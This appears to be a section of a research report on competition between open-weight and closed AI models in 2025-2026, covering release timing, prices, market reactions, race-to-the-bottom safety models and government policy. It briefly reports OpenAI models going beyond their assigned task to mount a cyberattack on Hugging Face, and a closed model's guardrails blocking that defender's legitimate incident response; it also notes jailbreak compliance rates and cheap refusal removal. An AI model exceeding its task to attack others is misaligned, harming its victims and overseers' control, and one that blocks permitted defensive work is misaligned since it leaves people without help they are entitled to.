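Most of the other advantages that Taboga lists come from the supplier rather than from closed weights. Anthropic and OpenAI sell their models as a finished service, with applications, enough chips for busy times, and a contract that sets out who is responsible when something goes wrong. A free download includes none of this, but a cloud company can add much of it to an open-weight model, as Amazon does with its legal protection for Ergo on Bedrock. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that Amazon also plans to adapt its partners' models to its new chips, so those models could become as fast as Ergo.

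Better models and the interaction data they collect therefore protect closed companies more than contracts and reliability do. Taboga thinks the data advantage may not last, because competitors can train on a closed model's outputs. If large clouds offer open models as a reliable service, and distillation gives those models some of the closed models' skill, the premium for closed models will depend increasingly on how far ahead they are on tasks where failure is expensive.

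## Do open and closed releases provoke one another?

Open and closed developers often release models within days of each other, and journalists tend to describe the later release as a response to the earlier one. That is accurate only if the first release changed the second company's plans, for example by leading it to bring a launch forward, cut a price or publish weights it had meant to keep private. Training a large model takes months, so a company responding within a week can only decide what to do with a model it already has.

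A link between two releases is documented if the company that released second named the rival's release as a reason. It is plausible if that company changed its plans and the timing fits a response, and unsupported if one release merely followed the other. Even a documented reason may not be the main one, because companies choose what they say in public.

### DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI

OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 at $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 as an open rival. DeepSeek (2025) claimed that R1 performed on a par with o1 and said that users could freely distil it and sell products based on it. DeepSeek charged $0.55 and $2.19 for R1, about a twenty-seventh of o1-preview's prices. R1 was even cheaper than general-purpose models such as GPT-4o, which cost $2.50 and $10. Taboga notes that the open weights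 also limited what anyone could charge for R1, because any host could rent chips and run it.

DeepSeek clearly treated o1 as the model to match, but o1 may not have prompted the R1 project, since DeepSeek already had GRPO, the method it used to train R1.

Investors took a week to react to R1, and Nvidia's shares fell 17% on Monday 27 January. The same day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that R1 was impressive for its price and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". He did not say which ones. OpenAI released its next model, o3-mini, on 31 January, but R1 probably did not change that date, because OpenAI had said when it announced the model in December that it was aiming for the end of January.

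R1 may have had more effect on prices. OpenAI charged $1.10 and $4.40 per million input and output tokens for o3-mini, about twice R1's prices and 63% less than it had charged for its predecessor, o1-mini. It presented this as the latest in a series of reductions that had cut its price per token by 95% since GPT-4. In June 2025, it cut the price of its larger o3 model by 80%, to $2 and $8, and credited more efficient software for serving the model. Both explanations may be true, but neither rules out pressure from R1, because competition affects how much of its savings a company passes on to customers. By June, OpenAI also faced competition from Google's cheap closed models.

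The evidence is better on openness. In a Reddit Q&A on 31 January, Altman said he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models, but added that not everyone at the company agreed and that the matter was not its highest priority. He also said OpenAI would show users more of its models' reasoning, and credited the change to R1, which showed its reasoning in full, unlike o1.

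OpenAI announced in March 2025 that it would publish an open-weight model and, after two delays, released gpt-oss on 5 August. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, linked the release to the "wrong side of history" remark and noted that OpenAI was keeping its most valuable technology to itself. At the launch, Altman gave the general reason that he wanted to get AI "into the hands of the most people possible" (Fortune, 2025).

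Two weeks later, according to Newsio (2025), he told CNBC that without such a release the world would mostly build on Chinese open models. He said this concern "loomed large" in the decision but was not the only factor. NDTV names DeepSeek and Moonshot's Kimi K2 as the models that influenced OpenAI. Kimi K2 came out in July 2025, more than three months after OpenAI announced its plan, so it can only have reinforced a decision already made. DeepSeek's R1 came out early enough to have prompted the decision.

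Albergotti (2025), in *OpenAI launches new open models, rivaling offerings by DeepSeek and Meta*, judged gpt-oss strong enough to compete with some of OpenAI's own closed products. Because OpenAI accepted competition for its own products by publishing the weights, the release is better evidence of real pressure than a token gesture would be. Attributing the release to outside pressure also suited OpenAI politically, however, because American officials were worried about Chinese AI.

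Taboga says US laboratories responded to R1 partly by releasing open-weight models, and also lists Google's Gemma and NVIDIA's Nemotron. But Google had released the first Gemma models in February 2024, eleven months before R1, and NVIDIA had published Nemotron weights that June, so of the three companies, only OpenAI changed its policy.

In August 2025, the closed release came first. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, and DeepSeek released V3.1 two weeks later. Fortune's headline described V3.1 as an open rival to GPT-5, priced to undercut OpenAI. DeepSeek could not have trained the model in two weeks. It could have chosen the release date or the price with GPT-5 in mind, but the order of the launches doesn't show that it did.

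### Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, amid a rush of releases. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) lists xAI's Grok 4.5 on 8 July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 within two days, and then K3. Thinking Machines Lab had released its open-weight Inkling the day before K3.

Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, up from $4 for output with its previous model, Kimi K2.6. Unlike DeepSeek, it did not try to undercut everyone. Artificial Analysis measured each model's average cost per task in its Intelligence Index.

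| Model | Weights | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | closed | 60 | $2.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | 59 | $1.04 |
| Kimi K3 | open from late July | 57 | $0.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | 56 | $1.80 |
| Grok 4.5 | closed | 54 | $0.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | open | 51 | $0.32 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | closed | 51 | $0.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | closed | 51 | $0.21 |

GLM-5.2 was the cheapest model at its level until the week before, when Meta and OpenAI released cheaper closed models with the same score. K3 cost about as much per task as GPT-5.6 Sol. On a separate test of long office tasks, it cost more to run than Opus 4.8, according to Artificial Analysis.

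Moonshot probably set K3's price with closed models' prices in mind, since a model that performs nearly as well can sell for nearly as much. But K3 is also almost three times the size of K2.6 and costs more to run. Until Moonshot published the weights, no other host could offer K3 for less. Moonshot was also short of chips, and a high price reduces demand.

Even at that price, Moonshot could not serve everyone who wanted K3. Within days it stopped selling new subscriptions and, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot AI Halts New Kimi K3 Subscriptions Amid Demand*, said that 48 hours of demand had taken it close to its limits. It promised to reopen subscriptions in batches, with separate plans for coding and general use. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) connects the pause to China's difficulties with AI chips. The shortage also limited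 how many customers K3 could take from Anthropic or OpenAI that month, so neither company needed to react as urgently.

On 24 July, eight days after K3's release, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which took first place on the index. K3 had just overtaken Opus 4.8, the model Opus 5 replaced, so the launch looked like a reply. 李's report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *中国模型加速AI明星“内卷”，Anthropic上新Claude Opus 5，性能逼近Fable 5，价格打对折*, describes the launch as a product of price competition, with low-priced Chinese models putting pressure on the market and business customers examining their AI spending more closely.

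Opus 5's price does not support this reading. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (Willison, 2026) notes that Anthropic charged $5 and $25, the same as for Opus 4.8, though the new model was better. The "half price" in many headlines compares Opus 5 with Fable 5, Anthropic's more expensive line. Earlier versions also improved without a price increase. Caixin's *Anthropic发新模型Opus 5 性能接近Fable 5价格砍半* (2026) reports that Anthropic had not raised the price of any Opus version since Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

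Anthropic also had reasons of its own to release Opus 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* presents the model as an answer to some complaints about Fable 5. According to Geo News' *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5* (2026), Anthropic offered it as a model close to Fable 5 without the price, stricter access rules or 30-day retention of user data. None of this coverage quotes Anthropic naming K3 as a reason.

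Eight days is also an unremarkable interval for that summer. Between the release of Fable 5 on 9 June and that of K3 on 16 July, a period of 37 days, the large American laboratories launched at least five closed models for general use: Fable 5, Sonnet 5, Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 and Muse Spark 1.1. That is one every 7.4 days. If launches came at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in any eight-day period would be

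1 − e^(−8/7.4) ≈ 66%

For Anthropic alone, which launched two of the five, the chance would be about 35%. Launch timing is not entirely random, but given these figures, a closed launch should often come just after an open one even if no company was reacting to another.

Anthropic could still have moved the date. Closed laboratories often finish models months before they release them, and some commentators suspect they keep trained models in reserve to answer competitors. Taboga calls the sequence consistent with that strategy but says no public evidence confirms it. Companies that must satisfy officials before a launch also have less freedom to time it against a rival's. Altman said OpenAI made "many changes" during weeks of talks with senior US officials before the wide release of GPT-5.6, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 for about two weeks in June after the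 US government suspended it.

K3 may have had more influence on another open developer, Alibaba, which previewed Qwen 3.8 on 19 July, three days after K3's release, and said it would publish the weights. The Decoder's *Moonshot pauses new Kimi K3 subscriptions after GPU demand maxes out* noted that this would be Alibaba's first such release "in a while". Alibaba may have changed its policy because it feared that developers would otherwise settle on K3, but the coverage gives no reason from the company.

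### Western open-weight releases in late 2026

Three Western companies published the weights of large models in the months after K3: Meta with Muse Spark Open in October, Mistral with Large 4 on 29 October and Amazon with Ergo on 1 December. The timing alone does not show that K3 prompted these releases.

Mistral is the least convincing case, because it has published weights since 2023. Meta did change course, after keeping Muse Spark closed from April. An editorial in The Indian Express, not Meta, linked the change to Chinese competition.

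Amazon's executives have been more direct, citing customers' worries about foreign models among their reasons for building Ergo. This documents Chinese competition in general as a motive, but not K3 specifically. Amazon probably began work on Ergo well before July, since only four and a half months separate the two releases. When Peter DeSantis, a senior AWS executive, presented Ergo, he compared it with closed models, saying it came close to the latest generation and was "ahead of the best models from just a few months ago", as Gillin reports.

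Ergo's prices are easier to connect with K3's. Amazon charges $1 for input and $3 for output, a third and a fifth of K3's prices, and DeSantis said this "isn't a promotion". Amazon has an obvious reason to charge less if it wants customers to choose its open-weight model over K3. But Ergo is also less than half the size of K3 and runs on Amazon's own chips, so Amazon might have set the same prices without K3.

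| Earlier release | Possible response | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Closed to open** | | |
| OpenAI's o1 | DeepSeek measures R1 against it | documented |
| OpenAI's o1 | DeepSeek starts work on a reasoning model | plausible |
| GPT-5 | date and price of DeepSeek V3.1 | unsupported |
| closed models of mid-2026 | K3's high price | plausible |
| **Open to closed** | | |
| R1 | OpenAI shows more of its models' reasoning | documented |
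| R1 | date of o3-mini | unsupported |
| R1 | prices of o3-mini and o3 | plausible |
| R1 and later Chinese models | OpenAI publishes gpt-oss | documented, as one factor |
| K3 | date and price of Claude Opus 5 | unsupported |
| **Open to open** | | |
| K3 | Alibaba promises the weights of Qwen 3.8 | plausible |
| Chinese models in general | Amazon builds Ergo | documented |
| K3 | Ergo's price | plausible |
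| Chinese models in general | Meta publishes Muse Spark Open | plausible |

None of the documented responses is a price cut or a changed launch date, but companies may have made such changes without admitting it. OpenAI can present an open release as a public service and a contribution to American competitiveness. It gains nothing by announcing that a cheaper rival forced it to lower its prices, so the lack of documented price responses is weak evidence that there were none. Tunguz describes a repeating cycle in which closed models pull ahead, open models catch up and the whole market moves faster. The public record supports the first two parts better than the third, because nobody can observe how fast either side would have moved alone.

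### How investors reacted to R1 and K3

Investors had money at stake in both episodes, so share prices offer a different kind of evidence from company statements. Taboga compared the two market reactions by measuring how much each share price changed between the close on the first day of a short period and the close on the last. For R1 he used 24 to 27 January 2025, because prices moved only after usage figures and outside analyses had circulated. For K3 he used 15 to 17 July 2026. The table shows some of his results.

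| | After R1 | After K3 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large US companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 (mostly technology) | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX (chip companies) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | not listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | not listed | −35.1% |

The broad indices fell by almost the same amount after both releases, but the biggest losers were different. Taboga attributes this to what investors learned from each one. R1 came with claims of very low training costs. If those claims held, AI companies would need fewer chips than analysts had assumed, and Nvidia would sell less. K3 came with no such claim and was priced close to its closed rivals, so investors learned mainly that there was one more supplier. That was worst for companies that sell similar models and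 little else, such as Zhipu, whose GLM-5.2 had been the strongest open-weight model until K3 appeared. Shares in Alibaba, which has other large businesses, barely moved.

The fear about chip demand has so far proved wrong. Nvidia's revenue was $82 billion in the three months to April 2026, up from $44 billion a year earlier. Cheaper models did not shrink the closed laboratories' business either. Taboga estimates that weekly use of closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on OpenRouter grew from 0.34 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 13.2 trillion in July 2026, although their share of the site's traffic fell from 64% to 23%.

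Taboga warns against treating the price changes as effects of the releases. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and the July period also coincided with a general fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. He adds that the releases' effects may have been larger than the falls, since other news may have pushed prices up. For example, if good news that weekend would have raised Nvidia's shares by 2% on its own, R1's effect would have been larger than 17%.

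Comparing Nvidia's shares with the index of chip companies helps separate these influences. After R1, Nvidia fell almost twice as far as the index, so something affected Nvidia in particular. After K3, it fell less than the index, which is consistent with a general fall in chip shares, and K3 may have had no separate effect on Nvidia.

The contrast between the two episodes is also partly due to timing. Zhipu and MiniMax listed their shares in January 2026, so investors had no shares in such companies to sell in January 2025. R1 might have hurt them as much as K3 did if they had been listed then. The periods also differ in length, with one trading day after the first close in 24 to 27 January and two in 15 to 17 July.

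### What bond prices add

R1 became famous partly because share prices fell, so studying famous cases can't show how investors normally respond to open releases. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) covers 47 releases from late 2022 to 2025, 23 open-weight and 24 closed. It tracks the yields on US government bonds, the yearly returns buyers get at the current price. Long-term yields partly reflect what investors expect of growth and inflation over decades.

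An earlier study by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi had found that long-term yields fell around releases of leading models, almost all of them closed. Björkegren added the open ones. For each release, he examined the 15 trading days before and after it. Many of these periods overlap, so he estimated all the effects together:

change in yield on a day = usual trend + effect of nearby open releases + effect of nearby closed releases + noise

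The effects depend on how many days away each release is. A day that falls three days after an open release and five days before a closed one counts towards both estimates. Adding up the daily effects gives the total movement around a typical release.

Relative to its trend, the yield on 30-year bonds fell by 13 to 18 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) around closed releases and rose by 11 to 15 around open ones. When Björkegren pooled the two kinds, the effects roughly cancelled out. The firmest result is the difference between them, 27 to 30 basis points, and he estimates that chance alone would produce one that large less than 1% of the time. The rise around open releases is less certain on its own, and in some of his checks it was hard to distinguish from ordinary movement.

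Open models tend to be weaker than closed ones, and more of them are Chinese, so such differences might explain the result. To check, Björkegren divided the releases by test score, by distance from the frontier and by whether forecasts of general AI had moved, and he divided the open releases by country. None of these divisions produced a consistent difference like the one between open and closed. He also randomly reassigned the release dates to two groups 5,000 times, and these groups seldom differed as much as the actual open and closed groups.

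The study doesn't show why yields moved. Open models may lead many ordinary companies to borrow and invest in AI of their own, which would push interest rates up. Or investors may expect the gains from open models to spread differently through the economy. Björkegren stresses that the sample is small and that his estimates measure the effect of releases only if companies choose release dates independently of other news that moves yields.

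If one company times its launch to answer another's, open and closed releases will cluster, and the calculation can separate their effects only by assuming that they add together. The data also end before K3, and Björkegren left out Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and Tencent because their English-language releases had been minor.

He also found that in 2023 and 2024, the shares of Nvidia and several large US technology companies did worse around open releases than around closed ones, but many of the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. When he included the 2025 releases, the difference for the S&P 500 shrank to about zero, and Google and Amazon shares did slightly better around open releases. Nvidia's 17% fall after R1 therefore looks like an exception among open releases.

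## How does this competition affect safety, and what have governments done?

A closed lab with a lead of only months may lose it by pausing to test a model or fix a fault. Once a model's weights are public, nobody can switch it off. Governments debated both problems in 2026, but few of their rules specifically address open weights.

### Why a close race can make developers careless

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ. It chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest

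score = c − s

finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by going below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth at most s − Δ to it, and letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The second team therefore has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

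s − Δ ≤ s × (1 − e), or s ≤ Δ / e

The leader can maintain a safety level of at most Δ/e, its lead divided by the enmity, capped at 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, that maximum is 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. Doubling the lead cuts the chance to 20%.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases in which each team knows only its own capability, or no team's capability. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for μ = 2, where the largest possible difference in capability counts twice as much as dropping all precautions.

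| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity reduce safety. Surprisingly, more information about where each team stands also reduces it. A team that doesn't know its position gains little on average from cutting corners, but a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut them to stay ahead. AI companies publish benchmark scores for every release, so their situation is closer to the one where teams know their positions.

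Armstrong and colleagues model a single race that one team wins permanently, but companies today release AI models every few weeks, and a careless release seldom ends the contest. The race model also treats precautions purely as a handicap, whereas Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks they can help a company compete. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts this but objects that Anthropic also induces others to race towards superintelligence, and finds even its best practices "woefully inadequate".

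In a later paper, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom, one of the three, argues that if everyone has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate developers, so more of them end up near the frontier. In the race model, that means more teams and a smaller Δ. A leader might need six months to build controls for a finished system, and in a tight race it would lose its lead by taking that time. It also could not accept a safe design that ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

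Bostrom also sees a benefit, since a tighter race makes it less likely that one developer or a small group monopolises advanced AI. He is sceptical that many AIs would keep one another in check. Developers who share code may build AIs with the same flaw. Open-weight models are an obvious example, since thousands of variants can descend from one set of weights.

He wrote mainly about publishing methods and code, and DeepSeek's technical reports make the race closer, as he describes. Publishing weights lets more people use the current model, which also gives more people the opportunity to misuse it.

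### The case for and against publishing strong weights

A closed provider can refuse requests, watch for suspicious accounts and withdraw a model. The US government was able to suspend Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but no government could have suspended Kimi K3 once its weights were public. Users who download a model's weights can also remove its refusals cheaply, and Özcan and colleagues cite a study in which users accidentally weakened refusals while adapting a model. One developer's restraint also achieves little, since Özcan and colleagues found that another company may freely publish a model that the first considers too dangerous.

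Some open-weight models had weak refusals to begin with. According to gu-log (2026), which summarises an Anthropic essay, CAISI found that DeepSeek's R1-0528, from 2025, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting round refusals, compared with 8% for American reference models. The essay also mentions an independent assessment in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons less often than American frontier models did.

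These results reflect how much effort developers put into refusals more than whether the weights are open. Even if DeepSeek had matched the 8%, anyone determined enough could still have removed its refusals. The danger of an open-weight model depends mostly on its capabilities, which refusal tests on the unmodified model measure poorly.

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from July 2026, makes the case for publishing model weights. Its signatories admit that modified versions of a released model are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that outside researchers can examine open models, find weaknesses and develop safeguards, while a closed model can fail in ways nobody outside its maker detects. They also argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that if a few closed providers supply everyone, each becomes a single point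 of failure.

That same month Hugging Face had to contain a cyberattack by OpenAI models that had gone beyond their assigned task. It first tried to analyse the attack with Claude Fable 5, but the model's guardrails couldn't identify Hugging Face as the defender. It then turned to Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 and contained the attack "very quickly", its head of machine learning, Yacine Jernite, told CNBC, whose report appears in Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*.

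This is good evidence that safeguards can hinder defenders. It is weaker evidence for open weights, because Anthropic could in principle give verified defenders a less restricted model. But a company under attack needs a model it can use the same day, and GLM-5.2 was available to download. The attackers were also closed models, so keeping their weights private did not prevent the incident.

The main disagreement is over whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In his reply to the letter, published by Anthropic, Amodei argues that it is at least as likely to help attackers more. He gives the example of biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly weaponise a virus with widely available materials, while producing a defence takes years even in the best case. The letter's argument is stronger for software, where defenders can often repair a flaw within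 days of finding it. An open-weight model that is good at finding bugs and poor at virology may therefore do more good than harm, but one with the opposite strengths almost certainly wouldn't.

### How much time does a lag of months give?

AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones in cyber skills by four to seven months, which gives defenders time to prepare. If a closed model's developer gives software companies access, they can use the model to find and fix flaws before open models can find them. That is enough time for many repairs, but too little for equipment that nobody updates and far too little to develop a vaccine against a biological threat.

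Competition also limits how long a closed laboratory can slow down alone. OpenAI said it paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August 2026 after the Hugging Face attack. In September, the company announced a broader pause for its most capable models and said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported.

Anthropic slowed down without an incident to prompt it. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks, to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend). According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic also paused new frontier releases until it gets better at detecting misuse.

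Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead over another American company, but an eighth to a quarter of the lead over Chinese models. Anthropic's closed rivals therefore limit its ability to delay more than DeepSeek or Moonshot do. Google, for example, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

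In September, Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the steps: outside evaluators working permanently inside each company, common standards and limits among companies in democratic countries, and then an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Amodei hoped to gain "even an extra year or two" for safety research, provided that China did not overtake the United States. He acknowledged that the size of the American lead limits how much democratic countries can slow down, as Kumari (2026) notes in *AI slow down*.

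A delay of one or two years would use up a lead of six to twelve months if everyone else kept their pace. To avoid this, the lead has to grow, China has to join the delay, or the followers have to slow down because the leaders do.

The last of these is more plausible than it sounds. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States, and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if it could not follow American work closely. That would make following worth about seven months. If American companies held back finished models for six months longer, Chinese laboratories would be learning from material six months older, and the true gap might hardly change. In *America First*, mtslive also expects that coordinated pacing in the United States would slow open models elsewhere.

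Cutting the leaders' computing power costs more. If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, as the estimates earlier in this report suggest, effective compute grows fifteenfold, and halving it sets a laboratory back by

ln 2 / ln 15 ≈ 0.26 years

or about three months. That is nearly half of a lead of six to seven months, which is consistent with ChinaTalk's view that such limits would cost a chunk of the lead without losing it. Both arguments depend on how much followers really gain from following. Nobody has measured that well, and if Chinese developers' own research accounts for most of their progress, a pause would cost the Americans more.

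In the eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, Meta, Mistral, Moonshot and Amazon all published the weights of large models. These models trailed the frontier, so their release didn't directly break the slowdown he had in mind, but it did shorten the time that any closed laboratory could wait without falling behind.

The best-documented Chinese replies came from state newspapers rather than developers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, China Daily called the American plan a response to Chinese competition and said a global safety framework without China was "not quite global". Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times described the plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies.

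Anthropic wants the United States to lengthen its AI lead over China. In early 2025, its CEO, Dario Amodei, wanted export controls to secure a two-year lead, and the United States could use part of that time for safeguards, according to Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa*. In May 2026 the company described a future in which the lead is 12 to 24 months. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China* says this would require closing gaps in the chip and cloud rules and cracking down on distillation. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses Anthropic of being unwilling to consider contradictory evidence.

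In the race model, this strategy could fail because safety depends on Δ/e, the lead divided by the enmity. Measures that double the lead don't improve safety if they also double the enmity. A lead of 0.2 with an enmity of 0.5 allows the same safety level, 0.4, as a lead of 0.4 with an enmity of 1. China Daily similarly argues that treating AI as a zero-sum race makes cooperation on its risks harder. The model can't be used to determine whether chip controls have had such an effect, because that is a political judgement.

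### The dispute over Chinese models in Washington

About four days after Kimi K3's release, reports appeared that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could sanction Chinese companies if they had stolen American intellectual property. On 22 July, more than 200 start-ups wrote to the administration to oppose a ban, warning that it would weaken them and leave the AI giants with a monopoly, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*.

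*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* appeared two days later with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and IBM. They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions", help start-ups and researchers get computing power, and fund shared datasets and evaluation tools. They also wanted the law to distinguish ordinary distillation from unlawful extraction. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* notes that they never mentioned China, Moonshot or DeepSeek directly.

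OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the first signatories. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had just reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open weights. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, said these warnings could lead to rules that entrench the largest companies. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, which left Anthropic isolated, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). By 3 August Microsoft listed more than 270 signatories, including Amazon, Mistral and SpaceX, which owns xAI.

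OpenAI and Google gave up little by signing the letter. Both already publish smaller open-weight models, and the letter doesn't require anyone to publish a flagship model. Many other signatories sell products used with models, such as chips and cloud services.

Amodei's reply is more permissive than the press coverage suggested. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States and use them for military dominance or repression, which could happen whether or not the weights are public. His second fear is misuse. He thinks open weights may carry more risk there, but that a ban on American businesses wouldn't stop the people likely to do harm. He asked for tighter chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation,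 and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

The position suits Anthropic commercially, since two of the three measures would hamper its cheapest competitors. But Amodei explicitly opposed the ban, which a company that cared only about protecting its sales would have had good reason to support.

At the start of December, no general ban on business use was in force, and Amazon was still offering models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot to its cloud customers. By then the government had focused on accusations of distillation and tighter chip limits. Amodei wrote in July that the administration had moved towards testing models before release. He said industry proposals would cover the most capable models, whether open or closed and wherever they were made, and would exempt start-ups and academics with weaker ones.

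The timing of such tests matters more for open-weight models. A closed provider can withdraw its model or add a filter if a fault turns up after launch, but the developer of an open-weight model has to fix faults before publication. Amodei wants testing to be global, including China, because a test that binds only American companies would not cover Kimi and DeepSeek.

In his November essay, he asks Congress for more, including a limit on AI systems that help build their successors. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic already waits 14 days before using a new model that advances the frontier to work on future models, except for safety research, and that Amodei wants a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag of 64 days falls within that range. If Congress limited the rule to models that advance the frontier, most open-weight releases would be exempt. However, an open-weight developer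 that took the lead would have to wait before publishing its model, because anyone could then use it for AI research.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, objects that Amodei says nothing about controlling the officials who could stop a model. He also argues that rules for a few rich laboratories would let those laboratories write the terms. President Trump has rejected a slowdown altogether, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

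### Rules in Europe and China

Under the EU AI Act, a developer that publishes a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation that regulators and downstream companies can otherwise demand. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers of those models must also assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public.

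DeepSeek-V4-Pro used about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training, which is almost at that threshold, and the later training stages probably take it over. Its replacement, V4.1-Flash, comes to about 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the same rule of thumb, less than half the threshold. As methods improve, a compute threshold covers fewer capable models each year, unless regulators designate them individually, which the Act also allows.

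The exemption also depends on the licence. DeepSeek's usual MIT licence should qualify, but Amazon's licence for Ergo and Mistral's for Large 4 probably don't, because they require some companies to buy separate rights.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code encourages open-weight developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to companies that build on the model, because nobody can monitor a model once it has been downloaded. Mistral committed to the code, according to reports at the time.

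China's 2023 rules on generative AI services apply to both open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues found that they deal mostly with content, intellectual property and users' rights. Politically, Beijing has favoured openness. The day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping urged the World AI Conference in Shanghai to encourage open source, and also warned about how fast AI was advancing. Fortune (2026) observed that Xi was making much the same case against restrictions as Nvidia and the other American signatories.

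Beijing may become stricter. Chinese standards and internet regulators say that AI development needs monitoring because it may go beyond human control, and The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) suggests that limits on open weights may now be necessary. Such limits would reach further than an American ban on using Chinese models, which would bind only businesses under American law and leave existing copies in circulation everywhere else. If Moonshot or DeepSeek never published a model's weights, nobody outside the company would have access to them.
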